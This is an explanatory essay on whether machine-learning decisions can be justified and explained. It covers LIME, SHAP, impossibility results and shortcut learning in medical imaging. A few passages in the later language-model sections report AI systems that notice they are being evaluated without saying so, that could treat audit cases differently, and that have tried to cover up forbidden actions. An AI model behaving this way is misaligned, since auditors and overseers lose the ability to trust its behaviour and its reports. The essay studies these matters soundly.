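The first rule in the Florida list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no convictions will be charged with a crime. Anyone can read this rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a secret score. But being readable doesn't make the rule justified. His age and sex are proxies, and so is the outcome, since being charged is not the same as committing a crime. A simple model trained on the wrong target, such as healthcare costs instead of need, is as mistaken as a complex model trained on that target.

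The list also needs auditing. Angelino and colleagues found that their lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted reoffending much more often for black people than for white people. Neither list used race, but the black people in the data were younger on average and had longer criminal records. The researchers say it is unclear whether their lists are fair, and claim only that people can debate a transparent model more easily. Debate may not be enough, since Sarah Wysocki lost her job even though IMPACT's formulas were public.

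### Opaque models in a supporting role

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman proposes that an institution may use an opaque model to support a decision if a person can explain the final decision without referring to the model. This proposal suits cases where no good readable model exists. It rules out systems that in effect make the decision and leave someone to check it.

One of Buijsman's examples concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A system could report that a patient has a 70 percent risk of sepsis, and the doctor would then have to accept or reject the figure. He prefers a system that suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. The doctor orders a test, reads the result and makes the diagnosis. If the patient asks why, the doctor can point to the result.

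That explanation is honest even though the model influenced what happened. Without the model's suggestion she might never have ordered the test, but the result supports the diagnosis regardless of who or what suggested the test. Her explanation is weaker on what she didn't do. If she missed another illness and the model never suggested testing for it, "the results pointed to sepsis" is only a partial explanation.

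Breast cancer screening fits the proposal less well. In a Swedish trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and a woman was recalled for further tests if either found something suspicious. Buijsman approves of this use because doctors make the eventual diagnosis without depending on the system. But if only the system flagged a woman's scan, nobody can explain her recall without mentioning the system. He grants that a recall is itself a high-stakes decision, so whether the screening meets his condition depends heavily on which decision counts as final.

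### When the model tips the decision

Suppose a loan officer reads an application and is inclined to approve it. She then sees the model's estimate of a 22 percent risk, changes her mind, and writes a refusal letter saying the applicant's debts are too high. The debts may be a good reason for refusal, but the officer refused because of the model's estimate, since she had already seen the debts and was going to approve the loan.

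Babic, Cohen and Savulescu could accept this letter as a justification, provided the bank doesn't present it as a description of how it reached its decision. The letter is misleading as an explanation even if the officer believes it, just as people believed their own explanations of choices they hadn't made. An honest letter would mention the score, and so would fail Buijsman's condition. The condition is therefore of little use if it requires only that someone *can* give an explanation without the model. It should require that the officer's stated reasons would have led her to the same decision if she had never seen the score.

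A bank can test this by hiding the score from officers in a random sample of applications. If officers refuse 30 percent of applicants when they see the score and 20 percent when they don't, at least a third of the refusals made with the score depended on it. The letters in those cases gave the wrong explanation, though the bank can't tell from the test which letters they were.

Buijsman's last example avoids the problem by keeping the score from the person who decides. A health insurer's system automatically pays claims it scores highly. The rest go to employees, who assess them without the system's help and approve many. A bank could do the same, letting the model approve the safest applicants and sending the others to loan officers who see only the file. An officer who refused an applicant and cited the applicant's debts would then be giving the real reason, unless the officer took the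 referral itself as a bad sign.

The model would still affect who gets refused. Imagine two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. The model automatically approves 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second, and officers refuse 20 percent of everyone they see. The refusal rates are

first group: 0.40 × 0.20 = 8 percent

second group: 0.60 × 0.20 = 12 percent

Every officer has applied the same standard and explained each refusal truthfully, yet people in the second group are refused one and a half times as often. If a woman in that group asks why the bank refused her but lent to a neighbour with the same debts, the true answer may be that the model approved the neighbour before any officer saw the file.

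## Whether explanation methods show what a model relied on

To tell a woman why its model refused her but approved her neighbour, a bank first has to find out. If the model is a short list of rules, the bank can look up the answer. If it is a deep network, the bank will probably run a post hoc explanation method. Its letter might then say that missed payments and high debts each contributed half of her risk score, but she may still not know whether paying off her debts would help.

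### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, starts from the idea that a model may behave simply around a single case even if it is too complicated to describe as a whole. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work without access to the model's internals. The program makes many altered copies of an applicant's file, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple model to the results. It chooses the simple model g that minimizes

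L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the bank's model, x is the applicant's file and z is an altered copy. The list z′ describes the copy in terms a person can understand, with a 1 for each feature still present and a 0 for each one the program removed. The squared difference is large when the simple model g disagrees with the bank's model. The weight π_x(z) makes disagreements count for less the further the copy is from the real file. D measures that distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in practice it often caps the number of features in the explanation, for example at ten.

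The simple model is usually linear, so the explanation is a short list of features with a number beside each. In one of Ribeiro and colleagues' illustrations, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and lack of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two ways LIME can fail. If the model's behavior is sharply curved even close to the case, no straight line will describe it well. The features used in the explanation may also be unable to express what the model relied on. For images, LIME greys out patches and records how the prediction changes, but if a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", no single patch is responsible. The same problem would arise if a hospital's portable scanner made the entire image slightly darker and the model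 relied on that. LIME could reveal that a model relied on a mark in the corner, because covering the corner would change the prediction, but it couldn't trace a prediction to darkness spread across the whole image.

### Dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley attributions come from game theory, which offers a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted the rule into a method called SHAP. Their program starts from the model's average output and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, recording how much the output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. The attribution for feature i is

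φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i. The quantity v(S) is the model's output when given only the applicant's values for the features in S. The second bracket is therefore how much adding feature i to S changes that output, and the first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

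Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only way to explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects that has three properties. The starting value and the attributions must add up to the model's output. A missing feature must get an attribution of zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, that feature's attribution must not fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee these properties, so the two methods can give different numbers for the same applicant and model.

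Most models can't run with features missing, so a program has to fill the gaps. SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing features might have, given the known ones. To save computation, programs often treat the features as independent. This can produce impossible applicants, such as one whose debt-to-income ratio doesn't match her debts and income. With 40 features there are about a trillion sets of features, so programs usually estimate the sum.

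The method works well on a linear model. Suppose each extra £1,000 of income lowers predicted risk by half a percentage point, and an applicant earns £10,000 less than average. If the features are independent, her attribution for income is −0.5 × (−10), or 5 percentage points. This is exactly how much her lower income raises her predicted risk, and she can work out how much a pay rise would reduce it.

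### Three rules with the same explanation

Suppose instead that a bank's model uses two yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has missed a payment, and whether her debts are high. An output of 1 means refusal. The baseline is a person with neither problem, written (0, 0), and the applicant, who has both, is (1, 1). The bank might be using any of three rules. The first refuses people with both problems, and the second refuses people with either. The third gives a risk score, the average of the two features, and doesn't refuse anyone directly.

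With two features there are only two orders, so the attribution for high debts is half of what the debts add on their own plus half of what they add after the missed payment:

- both needed: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- either enough: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½
- average: ½ × (½ − 0) + ½ × (1 − ½) = ½

The calculation for the missed payment is the same, so every rule gives each feature one half. But the rules treat her very differently if she pays off her debts.

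| Rule | Output now | Attribution for each feature | Output once she has paid off her debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if both | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Refuse if either | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Paying off her debts would get her the loan under the first rule, but under the second the bank would refuse her again even if she spent two years paying them off. The letter that attributes the refusal equally to each problem is accurate under both rules, because an attribution divides one output among the inputs, and many different rules can produce the same division.

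LIME's explanation depends on its settings. If it gives equal weight to all four combinations of the two features, the best straight line assigns one half to each feature under every rule. The line fits the "average" rule exactly but is off by a quarter at every point under "both" and "either". Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the line fits. The applicant would then see that something is wrong, but she couldn't tell whether she faced "both" or "either", because the error is the same size for each.

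If LIME's weighting is tight enough to count only changes to a single feature, the line assigns 1 to each feature under the first rule and 0 to each under the second. These values distinguish the rules, but an applicant whom the bank refused because of her missed payment and her debts would be baffled by a letter saying that neither made a difference. Babic and Cohen observe that mathematics alone can't settle the choice of loss, closeness or complexity, so somebody at the bank has to choose, and the choice can change the explanation.

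The bank could avoid the problem here by running the model on all four combinations and publishing the results. With 40 yes-or-no features, it couldn't try every combination, but it could remove each feature alone and each pair together, which takes 820 runs. That wouldn't reveal every rule, though it would answer most of the questions an applicant is likely to ask.

### Scrambling the model to test the explanation

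Researchers have no independent record of what a deep network relied on, so they have looked for ways to test explanation methods without one. Adebayo and colleagues proposed an early test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a prediction. If the map describes what a network learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning.

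The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in all layers at once, in one layer after another, or in a single layer with the others unchanged. Each time, they compared the new map with the original. In a linear model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the simplest explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In a second test, the researchers compared maps from a network trained on the correct labels with maps from one trained on the same images with shuffled labels.

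Some popular explanation methods failed to show what a model relied on. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM trace a prediction back through the network to the pixels and produce a map. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that these maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such a map may mostly trace outlines that are in the picture anyway. A doctor who saw the edges of a lung highlighted could easily conclude that the network had examined the lung.

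*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the task. In its experiments, one network learned to identify the shape in images containing several objects, and another learned to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Ordinary backpropagation also passed this modified test, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

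Passing is also weak evidence, because an explanation can change whenever the weights change and still be wrong every time. For instance, the half-and-half attributions above would change if the bank's model ignored debts, but they don't distinguish "both" from "either".

### A formal limit on attributions

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem in the two-feature example gets worse with flexible models. Their result covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's own effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

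A model with one feature shows the problem with completeness. Suppose income is the only input, an applicant's score is 0.7, and the average score is 0.4. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so income gets 0.3. It gets 0.3 whether a slightly higher income would raise her score, lower it, or leave it unchanged. The attribution compares her with the average applicant, but she wants to know what would happen if she earned a little more.

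The theorem generalises this. Pick two ways that a model might behave near an applicant, such as rising with income or falling with it, and any procedure for guessing which is true from the attribution alone. Let *specificity* be the procedure's lowest chance of being right across all the models that behave in the first way, and *sensitivity* its lowest chance across all those that behave in the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

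specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores ½ on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. Both strategies reach the limit, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than guessing. The proof keeps the model fixed near the applicant and changes it far away from her until the attribution equals any chosen number. This requires a model flexible enough to be changed in this way, as ordinary neural networks are, and a baseline that includes some people unlike her.

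Because a worst case may be rare, Bilodeau and colleagues also examined very simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random. Under their assumptions, the sign of the attribution gave the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time.

They then tested real networks on eight standard datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, took 20 test cases, and moved one feature at a time up and down by 10 percent of its range to see how the output changed. They compared the results with what a user would have inferred from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing, both for choosing which way to move a feature and for judging whether the model was sensitive to it. LIME and methods based on the slope of the model near the case sometimes did better on simple tables. On images, every method was close to guessing, though this was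 a demanding test because each feature was a single pixel.

Despite these findings, Shapley attributions correctly divide the difference between the model's output for an applicant and a baseline output. But people, including experts, mistakenly use them to answer other questions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who took near-zero Shapley values to show that certain entry criteria for clinical trials had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. A *counterfactual explanation*, which states a change that would have altered the decision, follows the same approach.

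### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspected

Explanation methods have exposed some models that relied on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that classified online posts as "Christianity" or "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation method LIME showed that the model relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this reliance. In another case, LIME showed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

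These successes are hard to reconcile with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that SHAP and Integrated Gradients could barely detect whether a network was sensitive to a feature. The results differ partly because the methods and questions differ. LIME removes a word and records how the prediction changes, which is close to what one wants to know about a suspicious word. Bilodeau and colleagues asked about small changes to an applicant's features, whereas SHAP compares her with people who may be very different from her.

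Finding the flaw also depended heavily on the human reader, since anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, and an ID number at the top of a list of reasons would alarm any doctor. But a network could instead respond to a faint texture that one brand of scanner leaves on an image. If it responded to that texture in the right part of the lung, a map could highlight that part and the doctor would see nothing wrong. Explanation methods are therefore most useful when the bad basis for a prediction has a name that people recognise, and a reassuring explanation is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

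### When the bank retrains its model

Banks retrain their models as new data arrive, and training usually involves some randomness. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) shows that this randomness can change how features rank by importance. In the paper's example, a credit model uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are closely correlated. If a bank trains the model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point, SHAP may rank income first in about half the versions and the debt ratio first in the rest.

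Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated in such a way that equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no ranking of the features can be faithful, stable and complete. A computer has checked the proof. Suppose one version of the model relies more on income and another relies more on the debt ratio. A *faithful* ranking has to put income first for one and the debt ratio first for the other, but a *stable* ranking has to be the same for both. A stable ranking could leave the two tied, but a *complete* ranking always places one feature above the other.

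A survey of 77 public datasets found unstable feature rankings in 68 percent of them. The researchers think the real share is probably higher, because the survey would have missed many cases. They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the attributions, and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. In their tests, this reduced the rate of ranking flips to below 1 percent.

The result is less damaging for an individual explanation than it may seem. It concerns a feature's average importance across many applicants and compares different versions of a model. Only one of those versions refused the woman, and a faithful account of that version can exist even if last month's version would have needed a different account. Unless the bank makes its decisions by averaging the 25 models' predictions, averaging over the models could even mislead her, because the average describes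 none of them.

The instability does undermine any lesson that the bank or the public draws from the ranking. If the bank announces that income matters most to its lending, this may be true only of the version of the model it happened to train. An auditor who looks for discrimination by checking whether a proxy for ethnicity ranks highly could reach opposite conclusions about the bank from one month to the next, even with the same data and customers.

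### Reasons that a language model writes

A *language model* is a network trained to produce text. A bank could have one read an application, recommend a decision and write the refusal letter. The model could give a plausible reason for a refusal without reporting what the refusal depended on, like the people who explained why they had picked a photograph they had in fact rejected. The reasons in its output therefore don't necessarily remove the need for LIME or SHAP.

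The natural test is to change one thing in the file and see whether the recommendation and the stated reasons both change. Suppose auditors submit 1,000 applications twice, changing only the applicant's name to suggest a different ethnicity, and the recommendation changes in 60 cases. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditors also submit 1,000 unaltered applications twice, and the recommendation changes in 40. The name therefore seems to account for about 20 of the 60 changes. If no letter gives the name as a reason, some of the letters leave out something that decided the case, although the auditors can't tell which ones.

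Such a letter may still be partly true. If it cites high debts, and the model would have approved the applicant without them, the debts were a real reason for the refusal, even though they weren't enough without the name. The auditors should therefore also test the reasons the letter gives, by removing the debts from the file and running the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the debts may have made no difference, or the applicant may have had a second problem that was enough for refusal on its own.

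Many language models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. There is a good argument that this working is often informative. If a model can't solve a problem without writing down the intermediate steps, those steps must contain some of what produced the answer. A bank that asks a model to calculate what an applicant can afford, based on a year of irregular income, may learn a lot from the working.

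This argument gets weaker as models need the written steps less. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that people can learn less from the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra than from that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These comparisons suggest that the older models' written reasoning was informative and that the newer models' may be less so. They come from safety research, not lending, but a loan decision is probably easier than many of the tasks the researchers used, so a model may have even less need to write anything down before making a recommendation.

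### Reading a model's internal activity

If the text leaves something out, researchers can look for it inside the network. As a language model processes a passage, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*, which carry information from layer to layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into sentences. The method trains two copies of the language model together. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to rebuild them from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly.

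In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes detected that it was being evaluated without mentioning it in its written output. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. If a bank's language model also detected signs of an audit, it might treat the auditors' 1,000 test applications differently from real ones, and reading its letters wouldn't reveal that.

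The method also revealed facts about users, such as their gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. This might be its most useful ability for lending, because an auditor could discover that a model had inferred an applicant's gender from a file that didn't include it. But a model can represent something without using it. To show that gender affected the recommendation, the auditor would have to alter the part of the activations that represents gender, or the clues to it in the file, and see whether the recommendation changed.

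Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. In principle, the two copies could settle on wording that works well for reconstruction but misleads a human reader. The researchers' measurements suggest that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is encouraging but doesn't show that any one sentence is true.

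A translation of this kind is much less than a full account of how a network works, and the people who once hoped for one now have more modest aims. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes. The equivalent team at Google DeepMind had already announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025).

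Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that many researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts in single neurons. Their examples included a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer of one early image network, almost no neurons made sense, but after some ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99 percent did. He now thinks, as a working hypothesis, that people can understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

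Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to wouldn't be enough to explain a refusal. A bank might identify one neuron for missed payments and another for high debts and still not know whether the network refuses applicants who have either or only those who have both. It would have to trace how the two combine in the applicant's case and then test the result, though the tracing would be much easier if each neuron responded to only one thing.

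### Whether a simplified explanation is good enough

Every explanation of a deep network leaves out nearly everything that happens inside it. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks this is usually fine. When a town council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that influenced the majority, such as protecting a park, and nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains. He argues that a brief explanation of a model's decision is often good enough for judging that decision if it accurately predicts what the model will do.

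An explanation should be brief, because people can't assess a reason they can't take in. It should also let them predict the model's decisions, so that they can check whether the stated factors were really at work. If someone claims that a parole model rates prisoners as high risk when their offence is serious and they are over 21, one can test this on new cases. A brief explanation can be enough to condemn a decision. Once people learned that the network identified wolves by the snow, they didn't need its weights to know that this was a bad reason.

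Like the critics of a double standard, Zerilli thinks that models should normally meet the same standard as people. He sees no basis for thinking that explanations of a network predict its behaviour less well than the reasons officials give predict theirs, and he adds that networks of this kind are too simple to have hidden motives. The last claim was reasonable for a network that only assigns risk scores, but it is harder to make about the newest language models, since Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

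Zerilli allows for exceptions. A short explanation isn't enough if it doesn't predict the model's decisions well, if many features matter about equally, or if the model has found a correlation that nobody can make sense of. Engineers who have to repair a malfunction also need more detail. The first exception rules out many short explanations. An applicant who is told "Missed payments and debts each counted for half" can't predict what will happen when she pays off her debts, but she can if she is told "We refuse people who have both." Zerilli's argument therefore supports some simplified explanations, but not a letter that only says each factor counted for half.

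Babic and Cohen, who call post hoc explanations "fool's gold", object even to ones that predict fairly well. They argue that the explanations aren't unique, because another method or setting would have produced different ones; that they are made after the fact; and that they are "insincere-by-design", because the program that writes them is built to imitate the model's outputs and has no access to the model's actual reasons. People deciding whether to blame someone for a decision usually ask what moved that person to make it, and Babic and Cohen think people can't learn this from an imitation.

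The dispute is sharpest in cases like Rudin's COMPAS example, where a simplified explanation cites race although the model may use only age and criminal record. Zerilli agrees that such an explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it is still valuable if it predicts the scores, because it reflects a real link between race and criminal records. Babic and Cohen can answer that a defendant who wants to accuse the court of using race needs to know whether it did.

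They have the stronger argument, but it doesn't rule out every post hoc explanation. If race and criminal record nearly always go together, a tester can't tell the two accounts apart by checking how well each predicts real defendants' scores, but can do so by altering a file and checking which account predicts the new score. If the tester changes only the defendant's race and the score stays the same, the explanation that cited race was wrong about the model, however well it had predicted real scores. An explanation that passes such tests deserves some trust, even though another program wrote it afterwards. But several explanations may pass, and a bank could then send a rejected applicant whichever one makes the refusal look most reasonable.

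## Whether predictions made on the wrong basis fail in use

If every model that relied on the wrong basis also made more mistakes, a hospital could find such models by counting mistakes and would have much less need for explanations. Reliabilists could then say that the right reasons matter only because they make a model reliable. Medical imaging is a good area for testing whether such models do make more mistakes, because researchers can compare results across hospitals and alter the images.

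### How a shortcut passes its test

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

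Held-out images could not have revealed this. At least three rules gave the right answers on them: judge by shape, judge by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. If all the rules agree on every test image, adding more such images won't show which rule the model uses. Developers usually split their records at random into training and test data, so any accident in how the records were collected ends up in both.

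In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources of shortcuts. Some correlations exist only in the dataset, as when every picture of a waterbird happens to carry a photographer's signature. Others exist in the world, since waterbirds spend more time near water. Testing on new pictures is more likely to expose the first kind. The signature will probably disappear when somebody else takes the pictures, so the model will start to make mistakes. Water will still be behind most of the waterbirds, so a model that relies only on the background may go on scoring well.

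### Models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together and measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The network scored 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on those from Indiana.

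Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking the X-rays only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

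A lower score in Indiana could have other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The model trained on equal rates scored lowest of the five on held-out data and highest in Indiana. A developer choosing by held-out score, as developers usually do, would have rejected the model that worked best elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. Two of the researchers' five main comparisons between hospitals also showed no significant drop.

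Early in the Covid pandemic, many developers made this problem worse by taking Covid images from one source and non-Covid images from another. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, trained one network on Covid cases from Germany and other pneumonia cases from the United States. It classified held-out images from those sources perfectly but did worse than guessing on images from other sources. A second network, trained only on images from the Valencia region of Spain, did somewhat better on new sources.

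| Task and training data | AUC on held-out data from the same sources | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: Mount Sinai and NIH | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Pneumonia: the same hospitals, equal rates of disease | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Pneumonia: the same hospitals, nearly all cases from Mount Sinai | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Covid: cases from Germany, other pneumonia from the US | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Covid: both groups from Valencia | 0.96 | 0.63 |

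DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found a similar drop and then altered the images to see what their networks had relied on. X-rays carry small markers that label the left or right side of the body, and the style of the markers differed between the sources. When the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray of a patient with Covid and one of a patient without it, the predicted log odds of Covid for the second patient rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

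A test on altered inputs can also reveal a shortcut in a product already on sale. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a network for recognising melanoma that regulators had approved for the European market. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles before and after drawing on the skin with a violet surgical marker. The network wrongly flagged 17 of the unmarked moles and 58 of the marked ones. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the photographs, the network flagged 3. They suspect that melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did. A clinic that never drew on moles before photographing them could have used the network for years without noticing the shortcut.

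### Shortcuts that work at every hospital

DeGrave and colleagues warn that a model can use a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital, so a reliabilist may need more than wider testing, despite what these cases suggest. They found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken elsewhere. If Covid were more common among men at both the original and the new hospital, a network could gain accuracy at both by recognising men. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their own networks' performance came from signs of the disease, even though some of that performance carried over to new hospitals.

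This can harm patients with collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat them by inserting a drain, which is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain when they are X-rayed. A model that detects only drains will find 80 percent of the cases at every hospital where this is true. It will miss all 20 untreated patients, who most need to be found. Zech and colleagues describe this danger. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports an earlier finding that six models trained to match images with text did better on X-rays with drains than on those without.

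A reliabilist can correctly reply that such a model is unreliable for the patients the hospital wants to find. But to discover that, someone has to think of testing the model separately on patients without drains. Neither the overall score nor testing the model at another hospital shows that this group matters.

Biology can produce the same difficulty. Oncologists often choose a treatment by *biomarkers*, such as mutations in a tumour, and some models are built to predict these from a microscope slide instead of a molecular test. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (2026), by Dawood, Branson, Tejpar and their colleagues, shows that the accuracy of such predictions varies a lot with the tumour's other biomarkers. The study covered 8,221 patients with four kinds of cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating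 in Biomarker Predictions*. If two mutations usually occur together, a model can predict one by detecting the effects of the other, and will then tend to be wrong about patients who have only one of the two mutations. For several biomarkers, the models added only modestly to what a pathologist could infer from routine features such as the tumour's grade. Dawood and colleagues think the models can help doctors decide whom to test first, but can't yet replace the molecular test.

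### Whether newer models still do it

Many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images. Even when those images come from many hospitals, the model may still be sensitive to differences between hospitals. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models for microscope slides by checking, roughly speaking, whether the images that a model represents as most alike tend to share a type of cancer or a hospital. Cancer type dominated in only one of the ten.

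A model can represent the hospital without using it to make a diagnosis, but there is evidence that these models' errors are also linked to the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises that study and a later one of 20 models, none of which was fully robust. In the later study, performance still dropped from one hospital to another after researchers corrected for differences in how hospitals stain their slides and then adjusted the models' representations.

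*Vision-language models*, which answer questions about images, can also fail by answering from the question alone. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems, which anyone can download, on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. A language model that never received the X-rays got 55.3 percent right, which was better than two of the systems that did. The researchers also swapped each X-ray for one with the opposite correct answer. Four systems clearly used the image, but they still kept about half of their previously correct answers, which were wrong for the new X-rays.

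Larger commercial models do better at ignoring the question but still have trouble with the image. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine of them in a study published in November, among them GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. They took 219 images that showed a lesion, such as a tumour or a polyp, and used a program to fill in the area with plausible tissue. Since a model might react to the editing itself, they also made a control version in which the program filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then calculated

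evidence sensitivity gap = share of erased images denied − share of control images denied

where a model "denies" a lesion if it reports that the lesion is absent or declines to decide. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that responds perfectly to the lesion scores 1.

The nine models correctly reported a lesion in 83 to 89 percent of the images that showed one. They also reported a lesion in 41 to 62 percent of the images from which it had been erased, and the gap between the two rates ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. Models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary images could therefore differ by 20 percentage points on the erased ones. None of the nine reported a lesion in a plain grey image, so something left in the erased images was prompting the answer, perhaps the surrounding tissue or an instrument in view.

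It may also have been the lesion, if the program had failed to remove all of it. Gurram and colleagues asked a radiologist and a gastroenterologist to check 36 of the erased images, and they still saw the lesion in 16. On the 20 images they judged clear, the nine models reported a lesion 43 percent of the time. With so few images, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32 to 56 percent, but poor erasing doesn't explain the whole result. The models also reported lesions in 9 to 31 percent of unedited images that were supposed to contain none.

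### Training a network to look at the leaf

When researchers find a shortcut, they can try to train it out of the model. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this with a network that detected a fungal disease in sugar beet. The researchers had cut discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar, a nutrient jelly, and photographed them with a camera that records many wavelengths, including some invisible to people. The network was 99 percent accurate on held-out images. This seemed too good for such a hard task, so the researchers used an explanation method to map what the network relied on, and found that for infected samples it relied on the agar.

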